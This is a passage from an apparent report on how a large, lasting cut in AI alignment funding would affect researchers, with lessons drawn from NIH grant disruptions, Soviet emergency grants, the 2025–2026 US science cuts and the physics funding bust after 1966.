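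A second grant that was still running when the first one expired probably protected the labs with several R01s, because they could move salaries to it. These labs were also about twice as large, which may have helped in other ways. All their R01s came from the same funder, the NIH, so they don't show that an alignment group needs several donors. A group with one donor could get similar protection against a late renewal by asking for two overlapping grants instead of one big one. If the donor left altogether, the overlap would give the group some time, but only another donor could replace the money.

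Bridge funding also works best when other funding will follow it. The late R01s resumed within months, whereas the reference shock lasts for years. Paying everyone until funding recovered would take $4.2 billion, the whole shortfall. A smaller fund could keep some teams together for six months or a year while they look for new donors, but it would have to choose teams with a reasonable chance of finding one.

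### When a boom stops

Alignment funding has grown so fast that even a pause could hurt newcomers. The closest precedent is the NIH budget, which rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003 and then stayed almost flat. Adjusted for inflation, it fell by 6.6% between 2004 and 2007. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) uses this episode to explain why a rise followed by a stop is so hard on young scientists. The paper has no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the study of late grants, but its explanation rests mostly on arithmetic.

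The number of scientists in a field this year equals last year's number, minus those who left, plus the new ones:

K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t − 1) + I(t)

Here K is the number of scientists, δ the share who leave each year, and I the number of new scientists. If a field has 1,000 people and 5% leave each year, it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If it instead grows by 100 people a year for five years, it needs 150 newcomers in the first year and 170 in the fifth. If it then stops growing, at 1,500 people, it needs only 75 a year. Openings fall by more than half without any budget cuts or layoffs.

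Economists call this the accelerator model, which they first used to explain why investment in factories swings much more than sales. In science, the swing affects people who begin training while funding is rising and finish after it has stopped rising. During the doubling, labs hired postdocs quickly, many of them from abroad, while the number of people running labs barely changed. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20–30% of the postdocs added in the 2000s to get academic research jobs.

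Fast growth also interrupts research, because labs have to recruit and train people, buy equipment and reorganise. These adjustment costs usually rise faster than the size of the change, so opening five labs at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If they rise with the square of the yearly change, adding 100 people a year for five years creates twice the adjustment costs of adding 50 a year for ten. This may be one reason why the doubling had no obvious effect on the number of American biomedical papers, which kept growing at a steady rate.

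When funding tightened, researchers applied for more grants. New submissions rose from 18,738 in 2003 to 22,150 in 2006, while the NIH funded 20% fewer of them. The success rate for first attempts fell from 17% to 8%, and revising an application could delay a project by perhaps a year. Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account by the same two economists, predicts that in the longer run researchers who keep failing to win grants will leave and students will choose other careers. Alignment funders would face a similar rise in applications, with far fewer grantmakers to read them if Coefficient were the donor that left.

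Between 2003 and 2006, NIH awards to people who had never held an R01 fell by 20% and awards to experienced researchers fell by 18%, so the NIH did not especially favour older scientists during the squeeze. But rejection was more serious for younger scientists, because a professor who lost a grant usually still had a job, while a postdoc who could not get a first grant might never have a lab. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026) cites earlier research in which some people who narrowly missed an early award left science altogether.

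Alignment is now in the hiring phase of this cycle, and its funding is growing much faster than the NIH budget did. If alignment funding levelled off in 2027, many of the people now in training programmes would find fewer openings than they expected. The reference shock is far harsher. In the example above, a field of 1,500 people can afford only 750. If it shrank only through 5% of its people leaving each year, it would need no newcomers for 13 years. Organisations couldn't wait that long, so they would dismiss people as well as stop hiring.

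Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a small stabilisation payment to every grant while budgets are rising. Universities would have to save this money for bridge support later. Alignment donors could do this now. A 5% payment on $1.85 billion would set aside about $93 million a year. That is only a tenth of one year's shortfall at the bottom of the reference shock, but it could pay for many six-month bridges.

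### Emergency grants after the Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union had one of the world's largest scientific workforces. When it broke up in 1991, public money for research nearly disappeared, and some scientists earned as little as $7 a month. By 1993 the number of researchers in Russian industry and higher education had fallen by about a third, according to Russian government estimates. The Academy of Sciences, which did most of the basic research, had lost only 6.5%.

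In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced $100 million for scientists in the former Soviet Union. The first programme gave $500, about a year's salary, to any active basic scientist who had published three papers in qualifying journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions. The money went out within four months of the announcement. More than 28,000 people received these grants. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, estimated that the grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the eligibility line, made them more likely to stay in science and had long-lasting effects.

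The simple rule allowed a regression discontinuity, the same kind of comparison around a cutoff that Jacob and Lefgren made for NIH applicants. For example, if two physicists each published two papers in 1992, one whose previous paper came out in 1988 qualified, while one whose previous paper came out in 1987 did not. Nobody knew in 1987 that the date would matter.

The comparison is imperfect because many eligible scientists never applied. In a 2011 draft of the study, Ganguli reports that being just above the eligibility line raised a scientist's chance of getting a grant by only about 15 percentage points. Scientists just above the line published on average about 0.4 more papers between 1994 and 1997 than those just below it. If the whole difference came from the extra 15% who got grants, each of them would have published about 2.6 more papers. A fuller model in the draft gives 1.9 extra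 papers, compared with a total of 1.7 for scientists just below the line. Dividing by a small share magnifies any error, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. A more cautious estimate, which compares everyone who was just eligible with everyone who just missed, is still about 20% more papers a year.

The effect on careers was also large. Only half of the scientists just below the line published anything between 1998 and 2002, and the draft estimates that a grant raised this share by 40 percentage points. This measure counts anyone who published, even from abroad, as having stayed, and everyone else as having left. The money would have lasted about a year, so its effect five years later suggests that it helped people get through the worst period and stay in touch with their field.

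These results are far larger than the 7% gain that Jacob and Lefgren found from a standard NIH grant, which cost more than 3,000 times as much. The difference supports their explanation that unsuccessful American applicants could find other money. Soviet scientists mostly couldn't. Ganguli concludes that research grants have high returns when a country has many trained scientists and little money to employ them. In the third year of the reference shock, alignment would be closer to that situation than it is today, so each remaining dollar would probably achieve more than it does now. But the comparison with the Soviet collapse is limited, because the field would still have half of its old funding.

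Outside Moscow, the grant strongly increased the chance that a scientist stayed in research. The draft finds no such effect in Moscow, which had higher living costs, more private jobs and more foreign funders, though the grant did seem to discourage scientists there from emigrating. Alignment researchers are more like the scientists in Moscow because many have good alternatives, so small emergency grants would probably keep fewer of them. BlueDot's average grant of $3,000 would not cover a month's pay at an AI company. A year's pay for 500 researchers, at an assumed $150,000 each, would cost $75 million, or about 8% of the yearly shortfall at the bottom of the reference shock.

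### Where displaced alignment researchers would go

No study has followed alignment researchers through tax records, so any forecast of where they would go must start from these other fields. The biomedical trainees had few good alternatives and still left. Alignment researchers who can train and test large models could often earn more at an AI company than at a nonprofit, so they would be less likely than the trainees to end up unemployed or badly paid, and more likely to leave the field. Mathematicians and philosophers working on theory may be closer to the biomedical pattern, because AI companies have less use for their skills. The 3-point estimate of the loss is probably much too low for the reference shock, because it comes from grants that the NIH renewed within months.

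People can also leave a field without changing jobs. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) examines scientists in the United States whose federal funding fell amid tensions with China. Starting in 2019, they became more likely than a comparison group to move away from their usual topics. An academic who loses an alignment grant could likewise return to ordinary machine learning, and a count of employed researchers would not show the change.

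A researcher's move to a company's safety team is best counted as a loss of independent research output, but not as the loss of a trained researcher. Her skills stay in the field, and she may get access to better models and be able to turn ideas into usable techniques faster. But she will mostly work on the company's priorities, may be unable to publish some results, and can no longer judge the company as an outsider.

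However, companies in the reference shock spend no more on safety than they would have anyway, so a displaced researcher may take a job that somebody else would have got. Suppose that 100 people lose posts at nonprofits and 30 of them join company safety teams, but the companies would have filled 20 of those 30 posts with newcomers to alignment. The field then has 90 fewer working researchers, not 70. Its researchers may be better, because the companies can choose from more experienced people, but those newcomers lose their chance to enter the field. The companies' safety teams are small, so even a few hundred extra applicants would affect who gets hired.

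Russian scientists' moves to the United States rose sharply in the early 1990s, after the Soviet collapse, and continued for several years (FREE Policy Briefs, 2014). Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive. Some moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. They had lost no grants, but they were competing for a limited number of jobs. A funding cut at nonprofits could likewise harm people who never depended on outside funding.

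A researcher who leaves to work on making AI more capable is a clearer loss. She produces no alignment research in that job, and her work may leave less time to solve the problems she used to study. A few more capabilities researchers may hardly matter when companies already employ so many, and it may help to have people on those teams who understand the risks, but neither makes up for the missing alignment work. Because alignment is a much smaller field, losing a hundred researchers to capabilities work would set it back seriously while speeding up capabilities research only slightly.

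This loss may be easier to reverse than the biomedical one. Someone who spends three years training large models keeps skills that alignment needs, and nonprofits don't require the unbroken publication record that universities often do. The main obstacle would be pay, since people would have to give up some of a company salary they had grown used to. Some would probably return once funding recovered, with experienced people who had a strong interest in the subject doing so more often than those who were new to the field when they left.

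All of this assumes that AI companies keep hiring. If AI shares crashed, they might stop, and displaced researchers would then be in much the same position as the biomedical trainees. More of them would probably leave both alignment and AI.

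## Surveys and counts from the United States cuts of 2025 and 2026

The studies of past cuts and late grants describe events that ended years ago. American science has been disrupted since early 2025, which shows how the first two years of a shock can unfold. The evidence from this disruption is weaker, because most of it comes from surveys and simple counts with no comparison group. The shock is also unusual, because the government's total spending on research grants hardly fell.

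### What happened to the money

In the first three months of the second Trump administration, the NIH paid outside researchers at least $1.8 billion less than in the same months of 2024, according to Science. Officials also fired about 2,500 of the agency's 20,000 staff. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NIH had terminated 2,291 grants and withdrawn $2.45 billion by late August 2025. Harvard and the University of California held almost half of these grants, probably because the administration was withholding money from some universities to make them change their policies.

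Counts that include frozen grants are higher. *Ginexi Written Testimony* (2026), a former NIH official's statement to Congress, put the total at 5,468 by April 2026. The National Science Foundation (NSF) terminated or froze almost 2,000 more, worth $700 million, according to Times Higher Education's *US science budgets have been spared. So why is no one celebrating?* Courts ordered the agencies to reinstate many of the grants, but about 2,600 were still frozen or cancelled in January 2026.

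In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting the NIH budget by about 40%. Congress refused and in February 2026 finalised a budget of $48.7 billion. The money still went out slowly. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) found that the NIH had committed only $5.8 billion to outside research by March 20, almost halfway through the fiscal year that began in October. AAMC's *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026* (2026) reported that the NIH had committed half of the year's total by the end of June. Partnership to End Addiction, a nonprofit, listed the autumn government shutdown and the loss of NIH staff among the possible reasons for the delay. Alignment funding could be similarly delayed if Coefficient Giving's grantmakers left.

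The NIH caught up, as its director had told Congress it would. By the end of September it had committed all $35.2 billion, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). But the number of grants fell from about 64,000 in 2024 to 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026. Competitive grants fell 19% in 2025 and then recovered to 2% below their 2024 level.

The same money bought fewer grants partly because the NIH began paying more of them in full at the start. Suppose an agency has $10 million for new five-year grants that cost $500,000 a year. It can start 20 grants if it pays one year at a time, but only four if it pays for all five years at once. The NIH paid about 25% of its competitive research project grants this way in 2025, up from 10% in 2024. Researchers who win such grants have more secure funding, and the agency has fewer bills in later years, but other applicants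 lose out during the changeover. An alignment donor who wanted to protect some organisations before leaving would face the same trade-off.

### Which researchers lost grants

Oliveira and colleagues sorted the terminated grants by the holder's rank. Each amount below is that rank's total awards multiplied by the share that the NIH withdrew.

| Grant holder | Grants terminated | Money withdrawn | Share of money |
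|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 1,044 | $1.72bn | 70% |
| Associate professors | 366 | $299m | 12% |
| Assistant professors | 251 | $94m | 4% |
| Postdocs | 100 | $7m | 0.3% |
| Doctoral students | 279 | $6m | 0.3% |
| Others | 251 | $333m | 14% |

Professors lost by far the most money. Oliveira and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the terminations fell disproportionately on early-career researchers, who held 27% of the terminated grants. Their data can't establish this, because they did not compare the terminated grants with surviving ones. But the table understates what junior researchers lost, since a professor's grant often pays the salaries of several postdocs and students.

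*Effect of the 2025 National Institutes of Health grants disruption* compares first-time and more experienced grant holders across 80,976 active grants, about 6% of which the NIH disrupted. First-time holders were 77% more likely to have their grants disrupted than similar holders with more experience. After accounting for differences between fiscal years, the gap fell to 22%, which could be due to chance. Newcomers may therefore have been only slightly more likely to have a grant disrupted, but they were less likely to have a second one.

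A study in the medical journal JAMA counted everyone who led an NIH grant. According to CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined*, the number fell 4.0%, from 52,137 in 2024 to 50,043 in 2025, the first drop in a decade. It had grown by about 2.9% a year since 2016. If that growth had continued, about 53,700 investigators would have been funded in 2025, so the actual number was about 7% below that trend.

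The loss was larger for the standard R01 grant. The number of researchers who won one fell by 24%, from 7,720 to 5,885, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. The success rate fell from 26% to 19% for researchers within ten years of their degree, and from 27% to 20% for established ones. As in the funding squeeze after 2003, young applicants fared about as badly as older ones.

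Some of the 2025 decline reversed quickly. NIH (2026) announced that 1,648 early-stage researchers won R01-type grants in fiscal 2026, the most on record and 25% above the ten-year average. It would therefore be wrong to treat the 2025 figures as the start of a lasting decline. The count doesn't show whether the people who missed out in 2025 were still in the field to apply a year later.

### Hiring, layoffs, admissions and papers

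Hiring seems to have slowed first. The Boston Globe (2026) surveyed NIH-funded scientists with a polling company and found that most had delayed hiring and a third had laid people off, as one would expect if lab heads leave posts empty before they dismiss anyone. *Existential dread* (Sundstrom, Olivant and Brewe, 2026) reports that physicists surveyed in July 2025 were already leaving posts empty. One had decided to take no new students or postdocs that year because the money might not last through a full doctorate.

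The Philadelphia Inquirer's *For U.S. medical researchers, shrinking labs and bare budgets* describes how one lab shrank. Rebecca Shansky, a neuroscientist at Northeastern University, applied for a grant at the end of 2024. Her application received a score that would probably have won funding, but the NIH postponed the meeting to decide on it. She let one technician go and did not replace a student who graduated. To keep a postdoc, she became department chair, which came with some extra money. By spring 2026 she was about to lose a second technician and expected to close the lab if no other grant came through.

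The health news site STAT surveyed nearly 1,000 NIH-funded researchers, and Jonathan Wosen reported the results in *'Like the Titanic'* (2026). By the end of the first year of cuts, more than a quarter had laid off lab members, and more than two in five had cancelled planned research. Two-thirds had advised students to consider careers outside universities. Among those whose grants the government had cut or delayed, 35% had all their money back by the end of 2025. Another 26% had recovered some of it and 27% none, according to Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026). Restored funding may therefore take many months to reach the people who lost it, even when a court has ordered payment.

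Universities began to pause or reduce doctoral admissions in February 2025, as quickly as labs stopped hiring, but the smaller classes did not start until the autumn. Molteni, Parker and Wosen, in *NIH grants plummeted $2.3 billion in Trump's first months*, asked 42 institutions about their new biomedical doctoral students and obtained figures for 16. Six of the 16 reported little or no change.

In spring 2026, the Inquirer reported that many research universities were still admitting fewer doctoral students. In physics and astronomy, about a third of 115 department heads told the American Institute of Physics that they expected smaller intakes in the coming years. Sundstrom and colleagues note that admissions and enrolment have fallen most among international students, so tighter visa rules probably account for part of the decline. A small class in one year means fewer new researchers about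 five years later, even if the next class is back to normal.

The cuts have hardly affected publication so far. None of the physicists in the survey mentioned publishing less, and only a few mentioned project delays. This fits the delay at the 22 universities. Researchers had already spent about 52% of the money from the terminated NIH grants and produced more than 14,000 publications, and they can still write up much of the work they had finished. Federal grants take two to four years to reach their peak output, so papers published in 2026 come largely from grants that began between 2022 and 2024. Most papers from the missing 2025 grants would have appeared between 2027 and 2029, so a normal paper count in 2026 is not evidence that the disruption was harmless.

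### How far to trust the surveys

People who have lost money or staff have more reason than others to answer a survey about funding cuts. About 9% of the scientists whom the Globe contacted responded. If none of the others had laid anyone off, the true share of labs with layoffs would be about 3%, rather than the third found among respondents. That is very unlikely, but the response rate is too low to rule it out from the survey alone.

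Response rates differ widely. *The ship is going down and we are powerless*, a survey of faculty who train young scientists, had one of the higher rates. At the other extreme, the American Society of Naturalists' *2026 July Survey* (2026) went to tens of thousands of members of ecology, evolution and marine science societies, and almost 1,000 took part. Two surveys focused on junior researchers. For *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients*, Shalev, Nowels and colleagues (2026) wrote to holders of the NIH's main career development grants. For *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain*, Dzurilla, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) invited people through astrobiology mailing lists.

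| Survey | Respondents | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundstrom and colleagues | Associate professors of physics | 55 of 56 | 98% |
| Sundstrom and colleagues | Physics graduate students and postdocs | 101, of whom 96 rated the impact | Required to attend a conference |
| Sundstrom and colleagues | Physics undergraduates | 152, of whom 104 rated the impact | Required to attend a conference |
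| *The ship is going down and we are powerless* | Faculty who train researchers | 277 of 490 | 57% |
| Shalev and colleagues | NIH career development grant holders | 1,904 of 6,118 | 34%, excluding undelivered emails |
| The Boston Globe | NIH-funded scientists | 367 of nearly 4,000 | 9% |
| American Society of Naturalists | Members of scientific societies | Almost 1,000 | 5% at most |
| Dzurilla and colleagues | Early-career astrobiologists | 165, of which 142 analysed | Unknown, because the invitation was open |

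The surveys with high response rates also found widespread harm, so self-selection can't explain all of the harm reported. More than half of each physics group described the effect on their research as negative or very negative. Only about a third of the training faculty who responded thought they would be likely to choose science if they were graduate students now. But the physics groups were not typical, because the associate professors all held large private grants from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, and the students and postdocs were attending conferences for women and gender minorities.

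The surveys also lack a comparison group. Labs lose people and drop projects every year, so a respondent may blame the cuts for a departure that would have happened anyway. Timing may also have affected the answers. The associate professors, who answered in July 2025, were the most negative, and the undergraduates, who answered in January 2026, when the outlook for the NSF budget was much better, were the least negative. Sundstrom and colleagues point out that the difference may reflect either the date or how much each group knew about grants.

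Survey questions about the future are the least reliable. In the astrobiology survey, 69% of respondents said delayed or cancelled government funding was already affecting their careers, and 89% expected it to do so in the future. More than half of the doctoral students, postdocs and junior scientists were unsure about staying in academia or did not plan to. Some will leave, but being unsure in a bad winter is far from resigning, and many doctoral students leave academia in good years too.

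Far fewer researchers report actual departures than say they are considering leaving. In the STAT survey, 13% of researchers said their labs had lost people to other countries, according to Ostertag (2026), in *Fact of the Week*. The Globe's figure was just over one in six. If a typical lab has eight members, as in Tham's study of late grants, and each affected lab lost one person, then losses at 13% of labs mean that under 2% of people went abroad. In a small pilot survey, *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*, 60% of respondents said they were considering research in another country.

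Surveys can miss harm too. A postdoc who has left research is unlikely to be on a list of current grant holders, and a lab that has closed may not answer. Tax records would cover many of these people but take years to become available. For now, reported layoffs and cancelled projects are better evidence than researchers' stated plans, though the percentages are uncertain.

### Damage without a budget cut

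The NIH spent its full budget in both years, so much of the damage must have come from how it spent the money and from doubt about what would happen next. The survey of career development grant holders gives the clearest evidence of doubt. Between April and June 2025, 42% of respondents reported a disruption to their funding, including 18% who reported a significant one. Another 55% had lost nothing but feared they would. 96% felt that federal policy had made their careers less stable, and 70% felt less likely to continue in research than a year earlier. Because only 42% had a disruption, at least 28% of respondents felt less likely to continue even though they had lost no money.

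Doubt about funding affects hiring because a lab head has to commit to people before she knows what she can afford. Suppose she will take on a doctoral student only if she is at least 80% sure of having the money. A good review score that makes her 95% sure is enough for her to hire, but if the funder stops treating the score as a reliable guide and her confidence drops to 60%, she won't, even if she later gets the grant. The NIH made a change of this kind when it dropped its paylines, the score cutoffs applicants had used to judge whether they could expect funding. The head of a cancer centre at the University of Wisconsin told the Inquirer that people used to start hiring after a good score and were now more likely to wait.

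The late payments caused similar trouble. Universities choose most of their doctoral students in winter and early spring, and by March 20, 2026, the NIH had committed only about a sixth of what it would eventually spend on outside research that year. A department that admitted fewer students in March could not admit more when a grant arrived in August, so for that year's class the delay had much the same effect as a cut.

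Researchers also spent more time applying for grants. NIH applications rose by 12.9% in 2025 while the success rate fell by 29.6%, according to Scientific American. These figures imply about 20% fewer awards and 42% more applications per award. Writing the extra proposals took time from research, even for applicants who eventually won funding.

In one respect, the reference shock could be easier to manage. A departing donor can announce which grants it will honour and when the last payments will arrive, which lets organisations plan around a known loss, unless the donor goes silent or keeps reviewing its commitments. But the loss would be far larger, and most independent alignment groups have no university behind them. Wisconsin used its own money to keep some labs from losing people while they waited for the NIH, whereas a nonprofit would have to draw on its reserves.

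## Histories of fields whose funding fell for years

Most of the natural experiments follow researchers for only about five years, and the American cuts that began in 2025 are too recent to show lasting effects. The reference shock unfolds over six years, and its effects would continue after that. The best evidence over such long periods comes from the histories of fields that lost much of their funding. American physics after the late 1960s is the main case, because its historians have good figures for jobs, students and publications. Three other cases resemble alignment in particular ways: the cancellation of a huge particle collider, two collapses in AI funding, and a foundation's withdrawal from nuclear security. None of these histories has a proper comparison group, so they are better for dating the effects of a cut than for measuring their size.

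### American physics after 1966

After the Second World War, American physics depended on the military much as alignment depends on a few donors. Kaiser's *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012) reports that the Department of Defense paid for the education of nearly all physics graduate students. The money grew even faster after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Hecht's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts* recounts that American universities awarded about 500 physics doctorates in 1960 and about 1,600 in 1970.

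Federal research funding for all fields fell for a decade after 1966 and, adjusted for inflation, did not regain its peak until 1983, according to Mody's *Santa Barbara, physics, and the long 1970s* (2013). Most of the cuts fell on physics and engineering. The historian Julia Menzel, in the American Institute of Physics' interview *Q&A* (2025), estimates that government funding for physics fell by roughly 50% in less than ten years, though the figure depends on how one calculates it. The reference shock to alignment funding is about as deep, but it happens faster and ends sooner.

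| Measure | Before the bust | Worst point | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research money, all fields | Peak in 1966 | About 1976 | Regained its peak in 1983 |
| Jobs listed with the American Institute of Physics | 514 for 449 applicants in 1962 | 53 for 1,053 applicants in 1971 | Only 2% of new PhDs had no job offer in 1980 |
| First-year graduate students | About 4,400 in the mid-1960s | 2,439 in 1980 | Began to rise in 1981 |
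| New doctorates | 1,681 in 1971 | 933 in 1980 | Still only 992 in 1983 |
| Median age of university physics faculty | 38 in 1973 | 44 in 1981 and rising | Expected to fall only from the mid-1990s |

Jobs became scarce within about two years of the funding peak. In 1968 the institute's placement service had 253 jobs for 989 applicants, according to Physics Today (2018). Hecht writes that 1,010 people competed for 63 jobs at one meeting in 1970. First-year enrolment must have started falling at about the same time as funding, because its small rise in 1981 was the first in 15 years.

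The number of new physics doctorates kept rising until 1971, because a PhD took four to nine years and students who had started during the boom were still finishing. The largest classes in the history of American physics therefore graduated into the field's worst job market, which made the number of new doctorates a poor measure of the field's health.

The National Academies' *Education and Supply of Physicists*, a review from the mid-1980s, describes an uneven recovery. At the start of the 1970s, about a quarter of new PhDs had no job offer when they graduated, compared with 2% in 1980. The share fell partly because industry was hiring and partly because far fewer people were graduating. University jobs hardly recovered. The assistant professors of the 1960s now had tenure and were decades from retirement, so departments had few posts to offer. In 1980 assistant professors made up only 14%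 of academic physicists, a lower share than in any other science. The National Academies expected the median age of physics professors to pass 50 in the early 1990s before retirements made room for younger people.

American students were slow to return. The rise in first-year enrolment in 1981 came entirely from foreign students, whose numbers rose from about 600 a year in the 1970s to more than 1,000 in 1983. The number of American first-year students kept falling until 1983 and rose in 1984, a year after federal research money returned to its old level. Enrolment seems to fall much faster than it recovers. It fell again in autumn 2025, within a year of the latest cuts (Lewis, 2026, *Enrollment in US physics graduate programs declined in fall 2025*).

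Most alignment organisations don't offer tenure, so a generation of senior staff is less likely to block the next one for 20 years. But students were slow to return, and the same could happen after the reference shock. Funders could restore all the money by the sixth year and still find that good applicants had chosen other careers.

### How much of the decline the cuts caused

The loss of research money was one of several problems for physics. The aerospace industry cut thousands of technical jobs, and the economy was weak. The government stopped deferring military service for undergraduates in 1967 and for graduate students two years later, which removed one reason to stay at university. Many students also disliked the field's links with nuclear weapons and the Vietnam War.

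Kaiser's figures for other subjects give a rough idea of how much these wider changes mattered. Between the early 1970s and 1980, new doctorates fell by 47% in physics, 42% in mathematics, and 39% in history, which had never received much military research money. Across all fields, they fell by only 8%.

The special troubles of physics made a difference of 39 percentage points if it would otherwise have followed the average field, but only eight if it would have followed the field of history. Neither comparison is good, because history departments also suffered from cuts in education spending, while the average includes subjects with very different job markets. The decline in physics training is therefore weak evidence for how many alignment researchers a given cut would remove. Even the size of the decline is a little uncertain, since Hecht puts the fall in physics doctorates at 37%, but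 a calculation from the National Academies' figures gives 44%.

Physics may also have grown too large to last. Kaiser compares the boom to a speculative bubble, in which enthusiasm attracts attention and then money, which seems to justify the enthusiasm. His main example is a claim that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. The number came from careful reports by Nicholas DeWitt, who had warned about its limits. The claim held only if one counted engineering, agriculture and health and left out science and mathematics. In physics, DeWitt's tables gave the United States a two-to-one lead. Physicists repeated the claim anyway, and after Sputnik it helped pass a 1958 law that funded 7,000 graduate fellowships over four years.

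Forecasters made the same mistake. In 1964 the American Institute of Physics reported that the country was short of trained physicists and that the gap would reach 20,000 by 1970. Seven years later its director, Koch (1971), asked in *On physics and employment of physicists in 1970* why the job crisis had come so abruptly. The forecasters had projected continued growth in demand without considering that the government might stop paying for it. Alignment groups that are expanding now because they expect a wave of donors are similarly counting on future funding, though they may be right.

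The bubble also makes it hard to say how much research was lost in the bust. According to Hecht, the number of articles listed each year in *Physics Abstracts*, which covers journals worldwide, grew by about 12% a year from 1945 to 1971, when it was more than 84,000, and by about 3% a year from then until 1999. Ten years of 3% growth from the 1971 level would give about 113,000 articles, 57% below the roughly 260,000 that growth at the old rate would have given. However, the count never fell for long, and much of the work was done outside the United States.

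That 57% is not a sound estimate of the effect of the cuts, because 12% growth could not have continued for many more decades. The same problem applies to alignment, where the funding on Manifund's list more than triples between 2025 and 2026. The projected loss will be enormous if that growth is extended for ten years, and much smaller if the boom is assumed to have been about to end. The funding path assumed without the shock could easily matter more than any effect economists have measured.

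### Where the physicists went

Few physicists were unemployed for long. The number of physics PhDs working in industry rose from under 5,000 in 1973 to more than 8,500 in 1981, and fewer than one in ten of them did basic research. The share of all physics PhDs working outside physics rose from 30% to about 40%.

Many of those people never came back, and new graduates kept leaving physics too. Before the bust, about 20% of new physics PhDs left the field within three years. The share rose to 30% in the early and mid-1970s and had not fallen much by the mid-1980s, even though physics jobs were easier to find by then. The National Academies concluded that people who no longer had to leave were now being drawn away by better opportunities elsewhere. This makes it less likely that displaced alignment researchers would return once funding recovered. They would have spent three or more years in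 well-paid AI jobs, and newcomers would have learned from them to see such jobs as the normal next step.

The decline was far from even across specialties. The number of doctorates in each changed as follows:

| Specialty | Doctorates in 1971 | Doctorates in 1981 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | 227 | 62 | −73% |
| Particle physics | 278 | 117 | −58% |
| Atomic and molecular physics | 124 | 65 | −48% |
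| Solid-state physics | 442 | 250 | −43% |
| Plasma physics | 86 | 65 | −24% |
| Astrophysics | 54 | 59 | +9% |
| Optics | 25 | 54 | +116% |
| All physics | 1,681 | 965 | −43% |

The drop in nuclear physics looks worse than it was, because the figures covered only one part of the specialty until 1983. Optics grew because lasers and fibre optics had paying customers, while particle and nuclear physics depended on large machines that only a government would buy. Hecht notes that physicists from harder-hit specialties moved into optics.

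Mody describes the same shift in more detail at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In the 1972 financial year, the university's basic research grants fell by 22%. The physics department started a master's programme in scientific instruments. Its students paid fees and built equipment for the faculty as part of their training. Virgil Elings, who ran the programme, gave up high-energy physics for medical instruments. He founded a series of companies and in 1987 co-founded a very successful maker of probe microscopes. Philip Wyatt, a theorist who had worked on telling nuclear warheads from decoys, turned a laser device for detecting germs into a tool for testing antibiotics.

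Some of the new work was much less useful. David Phillips, who helped with both projects, also built machines to test for extrasensory perception and sold a pen for finding acupuncture points. Mody chose these people because they were unusually adventurous, so they aren't typical of physicists, many of whom carried on much as before.

Some physicists turned to newly funded public problems. *Redefining Efficiency* (Turnbull, 2024) describes how the American Physical Society encouraged research on saving energy, partly to create jobs for its members. The society's 1974 summer school brought university physicists together with people from industry and the electricity companies.

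Kaiser argues that the bust also let physicists explore questions that the boom had crowded out, such as what quantum mechanics implies about reality. Some of that work later contributed to quantum information science. The physicist Orzel doubts one version of this story, in which frustrated particle theorists turned to these questions. He points out that leading figures such as John Clauser and Alain Aspect came from other specialties. Even if Kaiser is right, a few good ideas don't show that the field as a whole benefited from losing funding.

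If outside funding for alignment fell and the field followed the pattern in physics, research would move toward work that an AI company or a government would buy, just as private funders favoured applied research at the 22 universities. A smaller number of people would probably pursue unusual ideas while living on their savings. Expensive research with no customer would be most at risk.

### Discoveries in a shrinking field

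Particle theory had one of its best decades in the 1970s, while physics funding was falling. Physicists completed most of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and three of the four forces between them. A sceptic could take this as proof that funding matters little for discovery.

The timing suggests that the progress physics made while its funding fell depended partly on earlier spending. Kenneth Wilson, whose methods were central to some of this progress, began the work as a doctoral student at Caltech in the early 1960s, published his main papers in the early 1970s and won the Nobel Prize in 1982. He had trained and found a post while money was plentiful. The National Academies traced many of the field's honours in the 1980s to work young physicists did in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Many of the experiments behind the Standard Model also used accelerators that the government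 had paid for during the boom.

Theory is also cheap, because a tenured theorist needs little more than a salary and time. Menzel says the cuts particularly damaged experiments at universities and national laboratories and closed several accelerators. Particle physics could therefore lose more than half of its new doctorates while its established theorists did excellent work.

Nobody can observe the discoveries that the missing physicists would have made. If important results take 10 to 20 years to mature, the losses from the early 1970s would have come in the 1980s and 1990s, when other things had also changed. A famous alignment result in the third year of the reference shock would be poor evidence that the field had escaped harm, because the researchers who produced it would almost certainly have trained before the cut.

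Physicists eventually built new institutions, but only succeeded more than a decade after the cuts began. Wilson spent the early 1980s persuading companies and the Reagan administration to pay for supercomputing centres, and four universities got them. Other theorists founded independent institutes with a mix of public and private money. Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026) says the whole crash lasted 15 years and was worse than the one during the Great Depression.

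### The loss of one large facility

American particle physicists had recovered enough by the 1980s to plan the largest machine in the world. The Superconducting Super Collider was to smash protons together in an 87-kilometre ring under Texas. The House of Representatives voted against it in 1992, but the Senate and President George H. W. Bush saved it after forty physicists, including 21 Nobel laureates, protested. In October 1993 the House voted against it again and this time ended the project, as Wilson Quarterly's *Changed Partnership* recounts.

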